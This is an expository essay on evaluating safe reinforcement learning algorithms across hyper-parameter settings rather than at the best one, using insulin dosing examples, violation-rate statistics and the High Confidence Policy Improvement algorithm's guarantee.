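# Judging safe reinforcement learning across hyper-parameter settings instead of at the best one

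## Safe reinforcement learning, hyper-parameters and reported results

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error which actions bring the most reward over time. Safe reinforcement learning also requires the learned behaviour to meet a condition, such as doing no worse than a trusted existing behaviour or keeping a cost under a limit. Almost every such algorithm needs hyper-parameters, inputs such as a learning rate that a person or a tuning procedure chooses before or around the run. Results can depend heavily on these choices, and papers commonly report results for choices that worked well. A hospital that adopts such an algorithm may never find those choices, and may hurt someone while looking for them.

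Insulin dosing for type 1 diabetes makes the terms concrete. Patients inject insulin before a meal, and blood glucose that ends up too high or too low can be fatal. Chandak, Jordan and colleagues (2020), in *Towards Safe Policy Improvement for Non-Stationary MDPs*, worked with a dosing rule of the kind that doctors give to patients:

dose = (current glucose − target glucose) / CF + meal size / CR

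CF and CR have to suit the patient's body. In an invented example, glucose is 80 points above target, a meal has 60 grams of carbohydrate, CF = 40 and CR = 10, so the rule gives 2 + 6 = 8 units. Halving CR raises the dose to 14 units, which could push the same patient's glucose dangerously low.

A policy is a rule of this sort, mapping the state that the agent observes (the glucose level, the coming meal) to an action (the dose) or, more generally, to a probability for each possible action. Different values of CF and CR make different policies. Each step brings a reward, and the return is the sum of the rewards over an episode, here one day, usually with later rewards counting slightly less. One day's return depends partly on luck, so the relevant measure is the expected return ρ(π), the average return of a policy π over very many days. The underlying mathematical model is the Markov decision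 process, which consists of a set of states, a set of actions, the probability of each next state given the current state and action, and the rewards. "Markov" means that once the current state is known, the past doesn't help predict the next one.

### Two meanings of "safe"

Yamagata and Santos-Rodríguez (2024), in *Safe and Robust Reinforcement Learning*, found four meanings of "safe" in the literature: consistent performance, respect for constraints, an objective that matches what people really want, and openness to human intervention. Two narrower requirements are defined exactly, so an experiment can check whether they are met.

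Safe policy improvement starts from a safe policy, an existing and trusted one such as the doctor's prescription. The algorithm takes recorded data D and returns a policy, either a new one or the safe one unchanged. Leaving aside changes in the patient over time, the requirement is

Pr( ρ(alg(D)) ≥ ρ(π_safe) ) ≥ 1 − α

where α is the tolerated failure probability. The probability here runs over the data the algorithm happens to receive. If a thousand clinics each collected their own records and ran the algorithm with α = 0.05, we should expect no more than about fifty of them to end up with a policy worse than the doctor's. The requirement is silent on how much worse those fifty would be. It also concerns average returns, so a new policy can satisfy it and still produce an occasional terrible day. And an algorithm can meet it perfectly by never changing anything, which is why any report needs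 the size of the improvement next to the failure rate.

Constrained reinforcement learning gives the agent a cost signal as well as a reward. The agent should find the policy with the highest expected return among those whose expected total cost is at most a limit d. *CRAX* (Tomilin, Boustani and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of simulated robot tasks, describes this as the most widely adopted formulation. For insulin dosing, the cost might be 1 for every minute of low glucose, with a limit of 25 minutes a day. Because the limit applies to an average, a policy with 24 perfect days followed by one day with ten hours of low glucose would pass, at 24 minutes a day. Yamagata and Santos-Rodríguez describe stricter versions, including limits on the probability of a high total cost and limits that must hold at every step.

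Safe policy improvement specifies how often the algorithm may fail, whereas the expected-cost limit only defines an acceptable policy. Experiments therefore have to measure how often a given algorithm finds one. The usual measure is the violation rate, which is how often, in an experiment, the algorithm runs or returns a policy that breaks the requirement. Small differences in cost can change this rate. In *CRAX*, the limit is 25 per episode, and on the easiest version of one navigation task, an algorithm with a mean cost of 24.9 counts as safe while another with 25.1 does not.

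### What the user requires and what the user has to guess

*Evaluating the Performance of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (Jordan, Chandak and colleagues, 2020) defines a hyper-parameter as any input to an algorithm that is not the environment. Taken literally, this includes α and the cost limit, and Chandak and colleagues list α in their table of hyper-parameters, though they hold it at 0.05 throughout. It is better to treat α and the cost limit separately from the hyper-parameters, because the user chooses them according to how much risk and cost is acceptable. A user who raises α from 0.05 to 0.20 will probably see more policy updates, but only by accepting four times the risk, and the algorithm is no better. Loosening the cost limit doesn't improve the algorithm either. A fair comparison therefore fixes both for every algorithm. The hyper-parameters are the remaining inputs whose values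 the user has to guess, and a setting is one complete assignment of values to them.

Hyper-parameters come in two sorts, and the algorithm of Chandak and colleagues has both. The algorithm splits its data into two parts and runs a candidate search on the first to find a promising policy. A safety test then uses the held-out part to compute a lower confidence bound on the new policy's performance and an upper confidence bound on the safe policy's, each with error probability α/2. The new policy replaces the safe one only if its lower bound is higher than the safe policy's upper bound.

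The entropy weight λ is a search-side hyper-parameter. Entropy measures how widely a policy spreads its choices over the possible actions, and the candidate search maximises the lower bound plus λ times the entropy. The reason for the bonus is practical: a policy that always picks the same action yields data from which one can hardly estimate how other policies would have done. As Chandak and colleagues point out, λ does not enter the safety test. A silly value should therefore produce poor candidates that fail the test, and the patient stays on the doctor's prescription. What the user loses is improvement. (This holds for a single test. Over many rounds λ also shapes the data that later tests receive, so the separation is not quite perfect.)

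The number of terms in the forecasting curve is a safety-side hyper-parameter. To allow for a patient who changes over time, the algorithm fits a curve made of sine and cosine terms to a policy's estimated past performance and extends it into the future. The safety test relies on this forecast. If the curve has too few terms, it can miss a turn in the trend. The confidence bounds are then misplaced, and a worse policy may pass more often than α allows. Chandak and colleagues deliberately varied the number of terms to include cases in which the curve cannot match the true trend.

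In constrained reinforcement learning, the safety-side hyper-parameters are usually part of the objective that the agent learns from, and some of them have very large effects. PPOSauté, one of the algorithms in *CRAX*, adds to the agent's observations the amount of cost it may still incur, and a hyper-parameter called the budget discount controls how that allowance changes over an episode. Tomilin and colleagues tried three values on three tasks. At 0.95, the cost was between 84 and 102, against a limit of 25, so the algorithm in effect ignored the constraint. At 0.999, the cost fell to between 0.2 and 11.4, but the reward on two of the tasks dropped below zero. A user could not predict from the algorithm's definition which of these outcomes to expect.

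Three established constrained learners, PPO-Lagrangian, PID Lagrangian and FOCOPS, did much better. On two of the tasks, they stayed within about 1.5 of the cost limit in all but one of the configurations that Tomilin and colleagues tried. On the third task, however, removing the entropy bonus from PPO-Lagrangian raised its mean cost from 25.6 to 32.0. The entropy bonus seems to affect only how the learner searches for a policy, but these learners have no held-out test between the search and the final policy, so a poor search can lead directly to an unsafe policy. The sweep used three random seeds per configuration, so it is weak evidence about small differences. It also changed one hyper-parameter at a time, so it provides no evidence about bad combinations.

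### Tune-and-report

Most published results come from some version of a procedure that Jordan and colleagues call tune-and-report. Below, a trial means one run of an algorithm at one hyper-parameter setting with one random seed, the number that fixes the run's chance events.

1. The researcher picks a range for each hyper-parameter and a way of searching it: a grid, random draws, or an optimisation program.
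2. The researcher runs a few trials at each setting, say 10 trials at each of 50 settings.
3. The setting with the best mean result wins, and the other 49 drop out.
4. The researcher runs fresh trials at the winning setting with new seeds, say 100 of them, and reports only their mean and confidence interval.

Step 4 runs fresh trials with new seeds so that the reported score isn't inflated by picking the highest score in step 2. Even if all 50 settings were equally good, one would come out on top by luck, and its score would overstate how well it performs. The overstatement grows with the number of settings tried. Patterson, Neumann and colleagues (2023) call this maximization bias in *Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning*. They consider the two-stage procedure much better than tuning by hand or reporting the tuning runs themselves, both of which they describe as common.

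But tune-and-report serves only one of the three goals that Patterson and colleagues distinguish for an experiment. It estimates an algorithm's best performance after tuning, but it doesn't show how the algorithm behaves across settings or imitate the conditions of deployment. Its confidence interval reflects the variation between seeds at one setting. The interval doesn't account for the 49 rejected settings or the effort of finding the best one, and this omission is the core of the objection that Jordan and colleagues raise.

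Rankings can depend on tuning effort. On a *CRAX* task in which a robot pushes a block past hazards, FOCOPS earned a reward of about 50 at the base configuration, and three rivals earned between 25 and 34. Tomilin and colleagues then lowered one of the rivals' ordinary hyper-parameters, which limits how far each update can move the policy, from 0.3 to 0.1. All three rivals' rewards rose to about 81, and their costs stayed within one point of the limit. Researchers who tuned only their own algorithm could have reported either ranking in good faith. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, makes the general point that when one algorithm is tuned extensively and another is left at its defaults, the comparison measures tuning effort as much as algorithm quality.

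Papers on safe reinforcement learning still differ in how they handle hyper-parameters. *SB-TRPO* (2025) introduces an algorithm with one new hyper-parameter, picks its value from a light grid search between 0.6 and 0.9, and runs the competing methods with the default settings of a public code library. This treats the methods unevenly, but only slightly, because the new algorithm uses the same value (0.75) for every task.

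Safety also complicates step 3, because "best" now depends on both return and safety. According to the textbook, authors should state whether the safety constraints played a role in choosing the model. *Algorithm Distillation for Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (2026) is unusually explicit about this. Its experiments include a fixed multiplier, which weights cost relative to reward, chosen from a sweep of values between 0.3 and 1,000. The selection rule discards multipliers whose return is clearly below the return with no weight on cost, then picks the one with the lowest violation rate from the rest. Anyone can repeat such a rule if they can measure the violation rate at every candidate value, which in a simulator takes computer time.

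### When trying a setting can do the harm

When the system is a patient, measuring the violation rate at a bad setting means giving the patient bad doses. Users want a safe algorithm because mistakes on the real system have serious consequences, but tuning an algorithm usually involves making mistakes with it first. Jordan and colleagues list situations in which tuning is infeasible: slow simulations, agents with long lifetimes, no simulator, and systems where a bad policy is dangerous or costly to deploy. Patterson and colleagues give the example of data-centre cooling, where testing even a handful of settings can be unrealistic.

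The agent can also cause harm during training, before there is a final policy. Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel (2020), in *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods*, showed that the common Lagrangian methods, which adjust the weight on cost as they learn, tend to oscillate and overshoot, so that the agent breaks the constraint during training. Each extra trial on a real system would repeat these violations. Training also takes an impractical amount of experience. Tomilin and colleagues train each policy for 500 million steps, which would take about 950 years with one patient at one step per minute, the rate in the insulin simulator.

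The obvious alternative for the user is a simulator, and there is a good one for type 1 diabetes, approved by the US Food and Drug Administration. Chandak and colleagues used it, but they warn that the changes they simulated may not match those in a real body. Where no simulator exists, a user can try to learn one from recorded data, though Patterson and colleagues regard learning a model that stays accurate over long stretches as a largely open problem. Another option is to use the default settings from a code library, but the library's developers probably chose them on a small set of simulated tasks, which may look nothing like the user's problem.

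Finally, the user could avoid experimenting on the patient by running the algorithm at many settings on the same recorded data and deploying whichever policy passes the safety test. This can invalidate the test's guarantee without the user noticing. Suppose that 20 settings each yield a policy that is worse than the doctor's, and that each policy has a 5% chance of passing by mistake. If the tests were independent, the chance that at least one bad policy passes would be 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. Tests on the same records are not independent, so the true figure would differ, but a user who tries settings until a policy passes can no longer count on the chance of a mistaken pass being only 5%.

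So the user often has to commit to a setting with little or no chance to try it. To help this user judge how safe the algorithm will be, a paper could report the result at the best setting, the worst result in a plausible range, or the average over settings. Chandak and colleagues chose the average, drawing 1,000 settings per algorithm from a setting distribution (stated ranges with stated probabilities). How useful each figure is depends on how the user will choose a setting. Someone who picks by rough judgement from a sensible range is closer to drawing from it at random than to finding its best point.

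## How best, average and worst results differ: a worked example

An algorithm's violation rate at setting h, written v(h), is the probability that a run at that setting, on fresh data, ends with an unsafe policy. Over a distribution of settings, the lowest v(h) is the risk for a user who finds the safest setting, the mean is the risk for a user who draws a setting at random from that distribution, and the highest is the risk for a user who ends up with the worst setting.

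This example compares three algorithms, each with ten equally likely settings, and uses a tolerated failure probability α of 5%. The rates and any other unsourced numbers in this section are invented for illustration.

| Algorithm | Violation rate by setting | Best | Average | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0% at one, 30% at nine | 0% | 27% | 30% |
| B | 4% at all ten | 4% | 4% | 4% |
| C | 0% at nine, 40% at one | 0% | 4% | 40% |

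Judged by best results, A and C are flawless and B comes last, although only B meets the requirement at every setting. A's average of 27% is more than five times what the user accepts. B and C have the same average, and only their worst results show that C fails the requirement at one or more settings.

If a thousand clinics each pick a setting at random and run the algorithm once, B and C should each leave about 40 of them with an unsafe policy. With C, though, all 40 would be among the roughly 100 clinics that picked the bad setting. A clinic would also tend to use the same setting for every patient. With 50 patients and one run for each, a clinic using B should expect two unsafe policies. Nine in ten of the clinics using C should expect none, and the rest should expect twenty each. So C is worse than B if the 5% limit should hold for each clinic, but no worse if all that matters is the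 number of unsafe policies across the whole country.

The best case is also useful to someone with an accurate simulator and time to search, who could find A's one good setting and keep it. Jordan, Cohen and Thomas (2018), in *Using Cumulative Distribution Based Performance Analysis to Benchmark Models*, say such results show what an algorithm can achieve, not what it is likely to achieve. They don't think the mean is enough either, because it discards the variation. They recommend plotting the whole distribution of results, together with measures of its tail, such as the average over a fixed share of the outcomes at one end. Over the worst fifth of settings, for example, B averages 4% and C averages 20%. This average is less extreme than the maximum, which can depend on a single odd setting that no sensible user would choose.

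The interquartile mean, a popular summary, can hide a bad setting. To be robust to outliers, it drops the top and bottom quarters of the results before averaging. For C it would be 0%, because the bad setting is in the quarter it drops. Patterson and colleagues raise the same objection about individual runs. In one of their simulated tasks, a small share of the agents trained with DQN, a standard algorithm that uses a neural network to estimate the value of each action, learned to jump off a cliff at the start of every episode. They argue that leaving out such agents just ignores the algorithm's shortcomings.

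### Picking a winner from noisy trials

The table assumes that v(h) is known, but researchers have to estimate it from trials, and noise badly distorts the best and worst results. Suppose an algorithm violates in 10% of trials at all 20 of its settings, twice what the user accepts, and a researcher runs 10 trials at each. Each setting has a 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%, chance of showing no violations. About seven of the 20 settings should therefore look perfectly safe, and the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.65²⁰, which is above 99.9%. The worst result tends to overstate the violation rate. With probability 77%, at least one setting shows three or more violations, so the same algorithm looks 0% unsafe at its best and 30% or more at its worst. The average over all 200 trials is unbiased, with a standard error of about 2 percentage points.

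Ten clean trials are very weak evidence that a setting is safe, because a setting with a true violation rate of 26% would still produce them about one time in twenty. To rule out a rate of 5% by the same standard, a researcher needs 59 clean trials in a row at a setting chosen in advance. Patterson and colleagues found that about 5% of DQN runs went very badly on a simulated task called PuddleWorld. At that rate, ten runs have roughly a 60% chance of including no bad ones.

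The second stage of tune-and-report is meant to catch such errors. In the example, 100 fresh trials at the winning setting should show about 10 violations, so the researcher learns that the setting isn't safe. This works only if the researcher stops there. A setting with a true rate of 10% shows five or fewer violations in 100 trials about 6% of the time. A researcher who responds to each bad result by testing the next of the seven clean-looking settings has roughly a one-in-three chance of eventually getting a result that seems to meet the requirement.

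Noise also leads researchers to choose settings with a lower return. *The Cross-environment Hyperparameter Setting Benchmark for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) measured this loss for DQN on a group of small control problems. It first used 250 runs per setting to establish which setting was best on each problem. It then simulated researchers who had only a few runs per setting, and recorded how much true return they lost by choosing the setting that scored highest in those runs. With ten or fewer runs, which is common in the literature, tuning separately for each problem lost several times as much return as choosing one setting for all the problems. Presumably the shared choice does better because each setting's score then rests on more runs.

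With enough runs, the problem can become negligible. *An Empirical Comparison of Off-policy Prediction Learning Algorithms on the Collision Task* (2021) selected each algorithm's best setting from 50 runs per setting, then ran 50 more at that setting. It plotted the two sets of runs side by side for only one algorithm, and their errors did not differ significantly. This is reassuring for prediction error, which every run measures to some degree, but rare violations need more trials. If the true violation rate is 5%, 50 trials still have an 8% chance of showing none.

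A defender of best-case reporting could argue that real users also try several things and keep the best. This would justify reporting the expected best result after N tries, but not the single best result that a researcher happened to find. *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* (2021) considers the argument for repeated runs of one algorithm. Running it N times and keeping the best run amounts to a new algorithm whose results also vary, so a proper evaluation has to repeat the whole N-run procedure many times. The same reasoning applies to trying N settings. Reporting a single best result instead can matter in practice. Much of the published advantage of SUNRISE, an agent for Atari games, over an earlier agent called DER came from an evaluation protocol that inflated SUNRISE's scores in this way.

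### Bad settings behind a safe average

C shows that a low average can coexist with a dangerous setting, but the average does limit how many such settings there can be. Call the mean violation rate μ, and suppose that a share s of the settings have a rate of c or more. Those settings alone contribute at least s × c to the mean. The other settings can't pull it back down, because no violation rate is below zero. So s × c is at most μ, which gives

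share of settings with v(h) ≥ c  ≤  μ / c

By Markov's inequality, if the mean violation rate is 5%, at most 25% of settings can have a rate of 20% or more, at most 10% can reach 50%, and at most 5% can reach 100%. The mean alone can't give a tighter bound. C meets the bound exactly, since its mean of 4% allows at most 4% / 40% = 10% of settings to reach 40%, and 10% do.

An average of 5% rules out an algorithm that is dangerous at most of its settings, but every run could still end badly at one setting in twenty. The bound is almost uninformative for rates close to the mean. With an average of 4%, as many as 80% of settings could have a rate of 5% or more. The bound also requires the true mean, so a careful reader would replace μ with the upper end of the confidence interval.

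A guarantee that v(h) ≤ α at every setting is much stronger. A mean can't exceed the largest of the values that go into it, so such a guarantee makes the average safe under any setting distribution. The reverse fails, as C shows. To get back from averages to individual settings, one would need the average to stay below α under every possible distribution, including the one that puts all its probability on C's bad setting. An experiment uses one distribution, so a low average can support a claimed guarantee but can't establish it. A true average above α, on the other hand, refutes the claim outright, because at least one setting must then be breaking the limit. (Even a guarantee at every setting covers only a single use of the safety test.)

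### The average belongs to a range

An average over settings depends on which settings the researcher includes and how likely each one is. Suppose an algorithm has one coefficient to set. The algorithm violates its safety constraint in 2% of trials when the coefficient is between 0.01 and 1, and in 40% when it is below 0.01. The researcher draws the coefficient log-uniformly, so that each factor of ten is equally likely, as is usual for hyper-parameters whose plausible values span several orders of magnitude.

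The same algorithm can have very different average violation rates, depending on the endpoints of the range and the probabilities of the values in it. If the range starts at 0.01, the average is 2%. If it starts at 0.001, a third of the draws fall in the bad region and the average is about 15%. If it starts at 0.0001, half of the draws fall there and the average is (2% + 40%) / 2 = 21%. If the researcher keeps the range from 0.0001 to 1 but draws uniformly, less than 1% of the draws fall below 0.01 and the average drops to about 2.4%. The worst case depends on the endpoints but not on the probabilities, and it jumps from 2% to 40% as soon as the range extends below 0.01.

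Jordan, Cohen and Thomas accept that the sampling method "can greatly affect results". If one algorithm is tested on mostly poor settings and its rival only on near-optimal ones, the first will look arbitrarily worse. They want whoever proposes an algorithm to specify how to choose its settings. Failing that, they would sample uniformly from ranges that have worked on similar problems in the literature. This is sensible, but it still allows some tuning, because published ranges are partly the product of earlier tuning. In their own experiment, they took the ranges for PPO, a widely used learning algorithm, from the paper that introduced it, then modified them slightly to improve its performance on their pendulum task.

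A narrow range can be fair. If the developers know that values below 0.01 are unsafe and tell users so, a user who follows the advice faces a 2% risk. But the developers must have been able to give that advice before seeing the results on the problem at hand. If they trimmed the range after seeing bad results, the 2% risk applies only to a user with knowledge that no new user has.

Ranges can also differ between problems within one paper. Chandak and colleagues drew the entropy weight λ log-uniformly from 0.00005 to 1 for a simulated recommender system, but from 0.01 to 1 for insulin dosing. More than half of the recommender draws were therefore below the insulin range. Since λ affects the search and not the safety test, this difference probably matters more for the average improvement than for the violation rate. Still, the averages for the two problems represent users who choose λ from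 different ranges.

Publishing every trial's result with its setting would help. A reader who thinks nobody would use a setting below 0.01 could then drop those trials and recompute the average. But readers cannot recover results for settings the researcher never ran, which is a reason to start with a wide range.

### Spending a fixed number of runs

Suppose a researcher draws n settings at random and runs m trials at each. The estimated average then has the variance

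(between-setting variance) / n + (within-setting variance) / (n × m)

The between-setting variance measures how much v(h) varies across settings. The within-setting variance measures how much outcomes vary by chance at the same setting. When each outcome is either safe or unsafe, this variance is the average of v(h) × (1 − v(h)) across settings. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) derives the equivalent formula for tests of language models, with questions in place of settings and repeated answers to a question in place of trials.

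With a fixed total of n × m runs, the second term stays the same however the researcher divides them up. The first term shrinks as n grows. The most precise estimate of the average therefore comes from one trial at each of as many settings as possible. To see how much this matters, suppose that C's bad settings make up a tenth of a very large collection, so that any random draw has a 10% chance of hitting one. The between-setting variance is then 0.0144 and the within-setting variance is 0.024. For 1,000 runs, the standard errors around the true average of 4% are:

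| Settings | Trials at each | Standard error (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 | 0.6 |
| 500 | 2 | 0.7 |
| 100 | 10 | 1.3 |
| 10 | 100 | 3.8 |

The last row is nearly useless because there is a 35% chance that none of the ten settings is bad, in which case the researcher will report a thousand trials without a violation. The error bar can also be misleading. Miller warns against treating repeated answers to the same question as independent. A researcher with ten settings who made the same mistake with repeated trials of the same setting would claim a standard error of about 0.6 points when the real one is 3.8.

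Miller recommends asking a language model each question several times when its answers vary. In his example, with right-or-wrong answers and questions of evenly spread difficulty, getting a second answer to every question reduces the variance by a third, while doubling the number of questions would halve it. But someone has to write the new questions. Drawing a new hyper-parameter setting takes no such work, so there is less reason to repeat trials at the same setting. Jordan, Cohen and Thomas accordingly drew a new setting for every trial. Chandak and colleagues ran 10 trials at each of their 1,000 settings for the recommender system, but only one trial per setting for insulin dosing, where the simulator is slow.

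Single trials can't show which settings are unsafe. With one trial at each of 1,000 settings, B and C both produce about 40 violations, and the safe-or-unsafe outcomes alone can't distinguish the two algorithms. A setting with a violation in its only trial might have a violation rate of 4% or 40%. A plot would show violations clustered at one end of a hyper-parameter's range, but bad combinations of several hyper-parameters are harder to spot.

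Two trials at each of 500 settings would be a reasonable compromise. The standard error for C would rise only from 0.6 to 0.7 points. C should produce about eight settings at which both trials end in a violation, and B should produce fewer than one. That difference is enough to suggest that C's risk is concentrated, though estimating the violation rate at those settings would take many more trials there.

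Other goals can justify even more repeats. *How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?* (2024) deals with comparisons between two AI models where people or models give varying responses to each test item. For a fixed budget, collecting as many as 100 responses per item could make the comparison more reproducible than using more items with fewer responses each. This is consistent with the variance formula, which concerns the plain average. For example, a researcher who wants to know what share of settings break the 5% limit has to measure the rate at each setting precisely enough to tell whether it is above the limit.

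The formula also assumes independent trials. If a researcher runs all 1,000 settings on the same recorded patient data, an unrepresentative record affects every trial, and adding settings doesn't average out the resulting error. *Accounting for Variance in Machine Learning Benchmarks* (2021) recommends randomising as many sources of variation as possible, including the data split, the order of the data and the algorithm's random choices, because this lowers the correlation between runs.

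### Safety without improvement

An algorithm that never replaces the safe policy has perfect best, average and worst violation rates, but it never improves on that policy. Milder versions of this problem are harder to notice. Chandak and colleagues compared reserving half of the data for the safety test with reserving a quarter, on the recommender system with the user's interests changing slowly. Reserving a quarter instead of half lowered the violation rate from 4.7% to 3.6%, but it also lowered the improvement over the safe policy from 0.28 to 0.22 on their scale. They explain that a small test set makes the safety test harder to pass.

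For safe policy improvement, the violation rate is a product of two factors, which Chandak and colleagues use in their own evaluation:

Pr(unsafe policy) = Pr(new policy) × Pr(unsafe, given that the policy is new)

If an algorithm always returns a new policy and 5% of those policies are unsafe, its violation rate is 5%. An algorithm that returns a new policy only one time in ten, with half of those policies unsafe, has the same violation rate. A doctor has good reason to distrust a new prescription from the second algorithm, but can only know this if the frequency of updates is reported next to the violation rate.

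Return and violation rate also have to come from the same settings. Otherwise, a paper could truthfully report the highest return and the lowest violation rate in its sweep when no setting achieved both. Averages can mislead in a similar way. Suppose C's nine safe settings are safe because they never replace the doctor's policy, while the tenth always replaces it, with a large gain in 60% of runs and a loss in the other 40%. C would then have an average violation rate of 4% and, if the gains outweigh the losses, a positive average improvement. Yet every user would get either no improvement or a 40% risk of a loss. A plot of improvement against violation rate, with one point per setting, would have nine points at zero on both axes and the tenth far from them.

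## High-confidence policy improvement: a guarantee that should not depend on tuning

If an algorithm kept its violation rate at or below α at every setting, a bad choice of setting would be much less dangerous for a user who can't experiment safely. Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh (2015) set out to build such an algorithm in *High Confidence Policy Improvement*. They claim it has "no hyper-parameters that require expert tuning", and call an algorithm safe only if its guarantee holds however its hyper-parameters are tuned. Brunskill (2019) also asked for a "guarantee not contingent on the tuning of any hyperparameters" in *Lecture 15* of a Stanford course on reinforcement learning, in slides adapted from Thomas's.

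The user supplies recorded episodes, the tolerated failure probability α and a minimum expected return ρ_min. The algorithm outputs either a new policy or the message "No Solution Found", in which case the user keeps the safe policy. The probability that it outputs a policy with an expected return below ρ_min must be at most α. In the experiments, ρ_min was an estimate of the safe policy's own return. If that estimate is slightly too low, a policy slightly worse than the safe one can count as acceptable.

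### From recorded episodes to a new policy

1. The algorithm puts a fifth of the recorded episodes in a training set and the rest in a test set.
2. The candidate search uses the training set to find the policy with the highest estimated return among those that it predicts will pass the safety test. If it finds none, it picks the policy with the highest predicted lower bound.
3. The safety test estimates the candidate's return from each episode in the test set, using importance sampling.
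4. From these estimates, it computes a lower confidence bound on the candidate's expected return.
5. If the bound is at least ρ_min, the algorithm returns the candidate. Otherwise the safe policy stays.

Importance sampling makes it possible to evaluate a policy that nobody has ever run. It multiplies the return of each recorded episode by a weight:

weight = product over all steps of (candidate's probability of the recorded action) / (old policy's probability of it)

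Suppose a patient receives three doses in a day, and the old policy gave each recorded dose a probability of 0.5. If the candidate gives each a probability of 0.8, the day's weight is (0.8/0.5)³, or about 4.1. If the candidate gives each a probability of 0.2, the weight is (0.2/0.5)³, or about 0.06. Days that are more likely under the candidate than under the old policy count for more, and the average of the weighted returns is an unbiased estimate of the candidate's expected return. The weights can be computed without a model of the patient. The probability of a day is the product of the probabilities of the policy's choices and the body's reactions to them, and the reaction probabilities are the same under both policies, so they cancel in the ratio.

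But the weights can become enormous. In an episode with 30 decisions, a weight can reach 1.6³⁰, which is more than a million. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard confidence bound that doesn't assume a particular distribution, subtracts b × √(ln(1/α) / 2n) from the average of n estimates, where b is the largest value an estimate can take. If b is 1.3 million, even 100,000 episodes leave a deduction of about 5,000, although the true expected return lies between 0 and 1. In a real case from Brunskill's slides, 100,000 episodes of the mountain car problem gave a 95% lower bound millions below zero for a policy with a true return of 0.19.

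### Exact and approximate bounds

Thomas and colleagues avoid this problem by cutting off large estimates. They replace every weighted return above some value c with c itself. This can only lower the average, so a lower bound on the truncated average is also a lower bound on the true one. With M and V as the mean and variance of the n truncated estimates, the bound is

M − √(2V ln(2/α) / n) − 7c ln(2/α) / (3(n − 1))

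The safety test has a hyper-parameter, c, but the guarantee holds for any c chosen without looking at the estimates used to compute the bound. The algorithm therefore sets c automatically from a twentieth of the estimates and computes the bound from the rest. A poor c makes the bound needlessly low, so good candidates fail the test.

This bound is exact, meaning its error probability is at most α whatever the distribution of the returns, but it needs a lot of data. With α = 5% and c = 10, the last term alone is 0.87 for 100 estimates and still 0.09 for 1,000, on a scale where returns run from 0 to 1.

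Two alternatives need less data but are only approximate. Student's t-test assumes that the average of the estimates follows a normal distribution, which becomes reasonable as their number grows. The BCa bootstrap resamples the estimates with replacement 2,000 times and uses the spread of the resulting averages. Thomas and colleagues call the algorithm "semi-safe" when it uses either of these. They tested all three bounds on an artificial skewed distribution, 100,000 times at each sample size from 20 to 2,000. The exact bound was never wrong. The t-test's error rate was below 5% for small samples and approached 5% for large ones, while the bootstrap's stayed around 5% throughout.

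That is encouraging, but whether the t-test is conservative depends on the direction of the skew. If one estimate in a hundred is huge, a sample of 50 will contain none of them about 60% of the time, and its average will then be too low. This usually makes a lower bound on return more conservative, but with an upper bound on cost, the same skew would make a dangerous policy look acceptable.

### What the experiments measured

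Thomas and colleagues tested the algorithm with α = 5% on three problems. In a 4 × 4 gridworld, the agent walks from one corner to the opposite one. In mountain car, a weak car has to build up momentum to climb a hill. In a digital marketing task based on data from a Fortune 20 company, the policy chooses advertisements for visitors to a web page.

On mountain car, the exact bound never allowed a policy change with 50 episodes, but it allowed an improvement with 900. With 5,000 episodes, all three bounds led to an optimal policy. The approximate bounds needed less data than the exact one, and the bootstrap needed the least.

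The researchers also ran the algorithm repeatedly, collecting new episodes with the best policy accepted so far. Repetition can help because better policies produce data that are more informative about even better ones. On all three problems, the exact bound needed the most episodes and the bootstrap generally did best, with improvements after as few as 50 episodes. On mountain car with 200 episodes, a single run with either approximate bound reached an average normalised return of about 0.6, and the repeated version reached 0.7 to 0.86.

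The algorithm wrongly accepted a policy in fewer than 0.6% of cases on mountain car, and never on the other two problems. The marketing result is weak evidence on its own, because each version of the algorithm had only ten trials, too few to reliably detect a 5% failure rate.

None of these experiments compared results across a range of settings, so they didn't test the claim about tuning directly, and the case for safety without tuning rests on a proof. The algorithm does have hyper-parameters in the broad sense, such as the share of data used for testing, the form of the policy and the number of new episodes between updates. Thomas and colleagues set the last of these according to available computing time and didn't tune it. UMass Amherst's *Safety Test*, a tutorial on building such algorithms, uses 40% of the data for the candidate search instead of 20%, and describes this choice as arbitrary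 and the best split as an open question.

### Why a bad search can't break the guarantee

Suppose that the candidate search, at some setting h, produces an unsafe policy, one whose true return is below ρ_min. It passes the safety test only if its lower bound is at least ρ_min, and so only if the bound is above the policy's true return. A valid bound makes this mistake with probability at most α. The test data played no part in choosing the candidate, so this holds for any candidate, including one that an enemy of the user picked from the training data. Therefore

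v(h) = Pr(unsafe candidate at h) × Pr(pass, given an unsafe candidate) ≤ α × Pr(unsafe candidate at h)

and the violation rate is at most α at every setting. The best, average and worst rates are then all within the limit.

The formula also helps explain why measured rates are often far below α. If a sensible setting yields an unsafe candidate one time in five, its violation rate can't exceed 1% when α is 5%. The search's hyper-parameters still affect the violation rate, but they can't raise it above α.

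A bad setting reduces improvement. When training data are scarce, the search tends to overfit, finding a policy that looks excellent on the training set but then fails the safety test. Thomas and colleagues reduced this by mixing the candidate with the safe policy. With a mixing weight of 0.5, for example, an action that has a probability of 0.4 under the safe policy can only end up between 0.2 and 0.7. The algorithm chooses the weight by cross-validation, which repeatedly holds back part of the training set to test each weight. With the exact bound, this reduced the number of mountain car episodes needed from 900 to 400. A user without cross-validation would have waited longer for a better policy but would have been no less safe.

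A bad setting can make new policies less trustworthy even when the violation rate stays within α. If nearly every candidate is unsafe, most of the few that pass the test may be unsafe too. The probability that a policy is unsafe, given that it passed, can therefore exceed α.

### Trying again until something passes

The proof covers a single test, so it doesn't protect a user who tries new settings until a policy passes. After k tries, the probability of at least one mistaken pass can be as high as kα, the sum of the individual probabilities. For ten tries at α = 5%, this limit is 50%. If the ten tests are independent and every candidate is unsafe, the probability can reach 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. Collecting new test data for every try doesn't solve the problem, because it makes the tests independent and the probability can still reach 40%.

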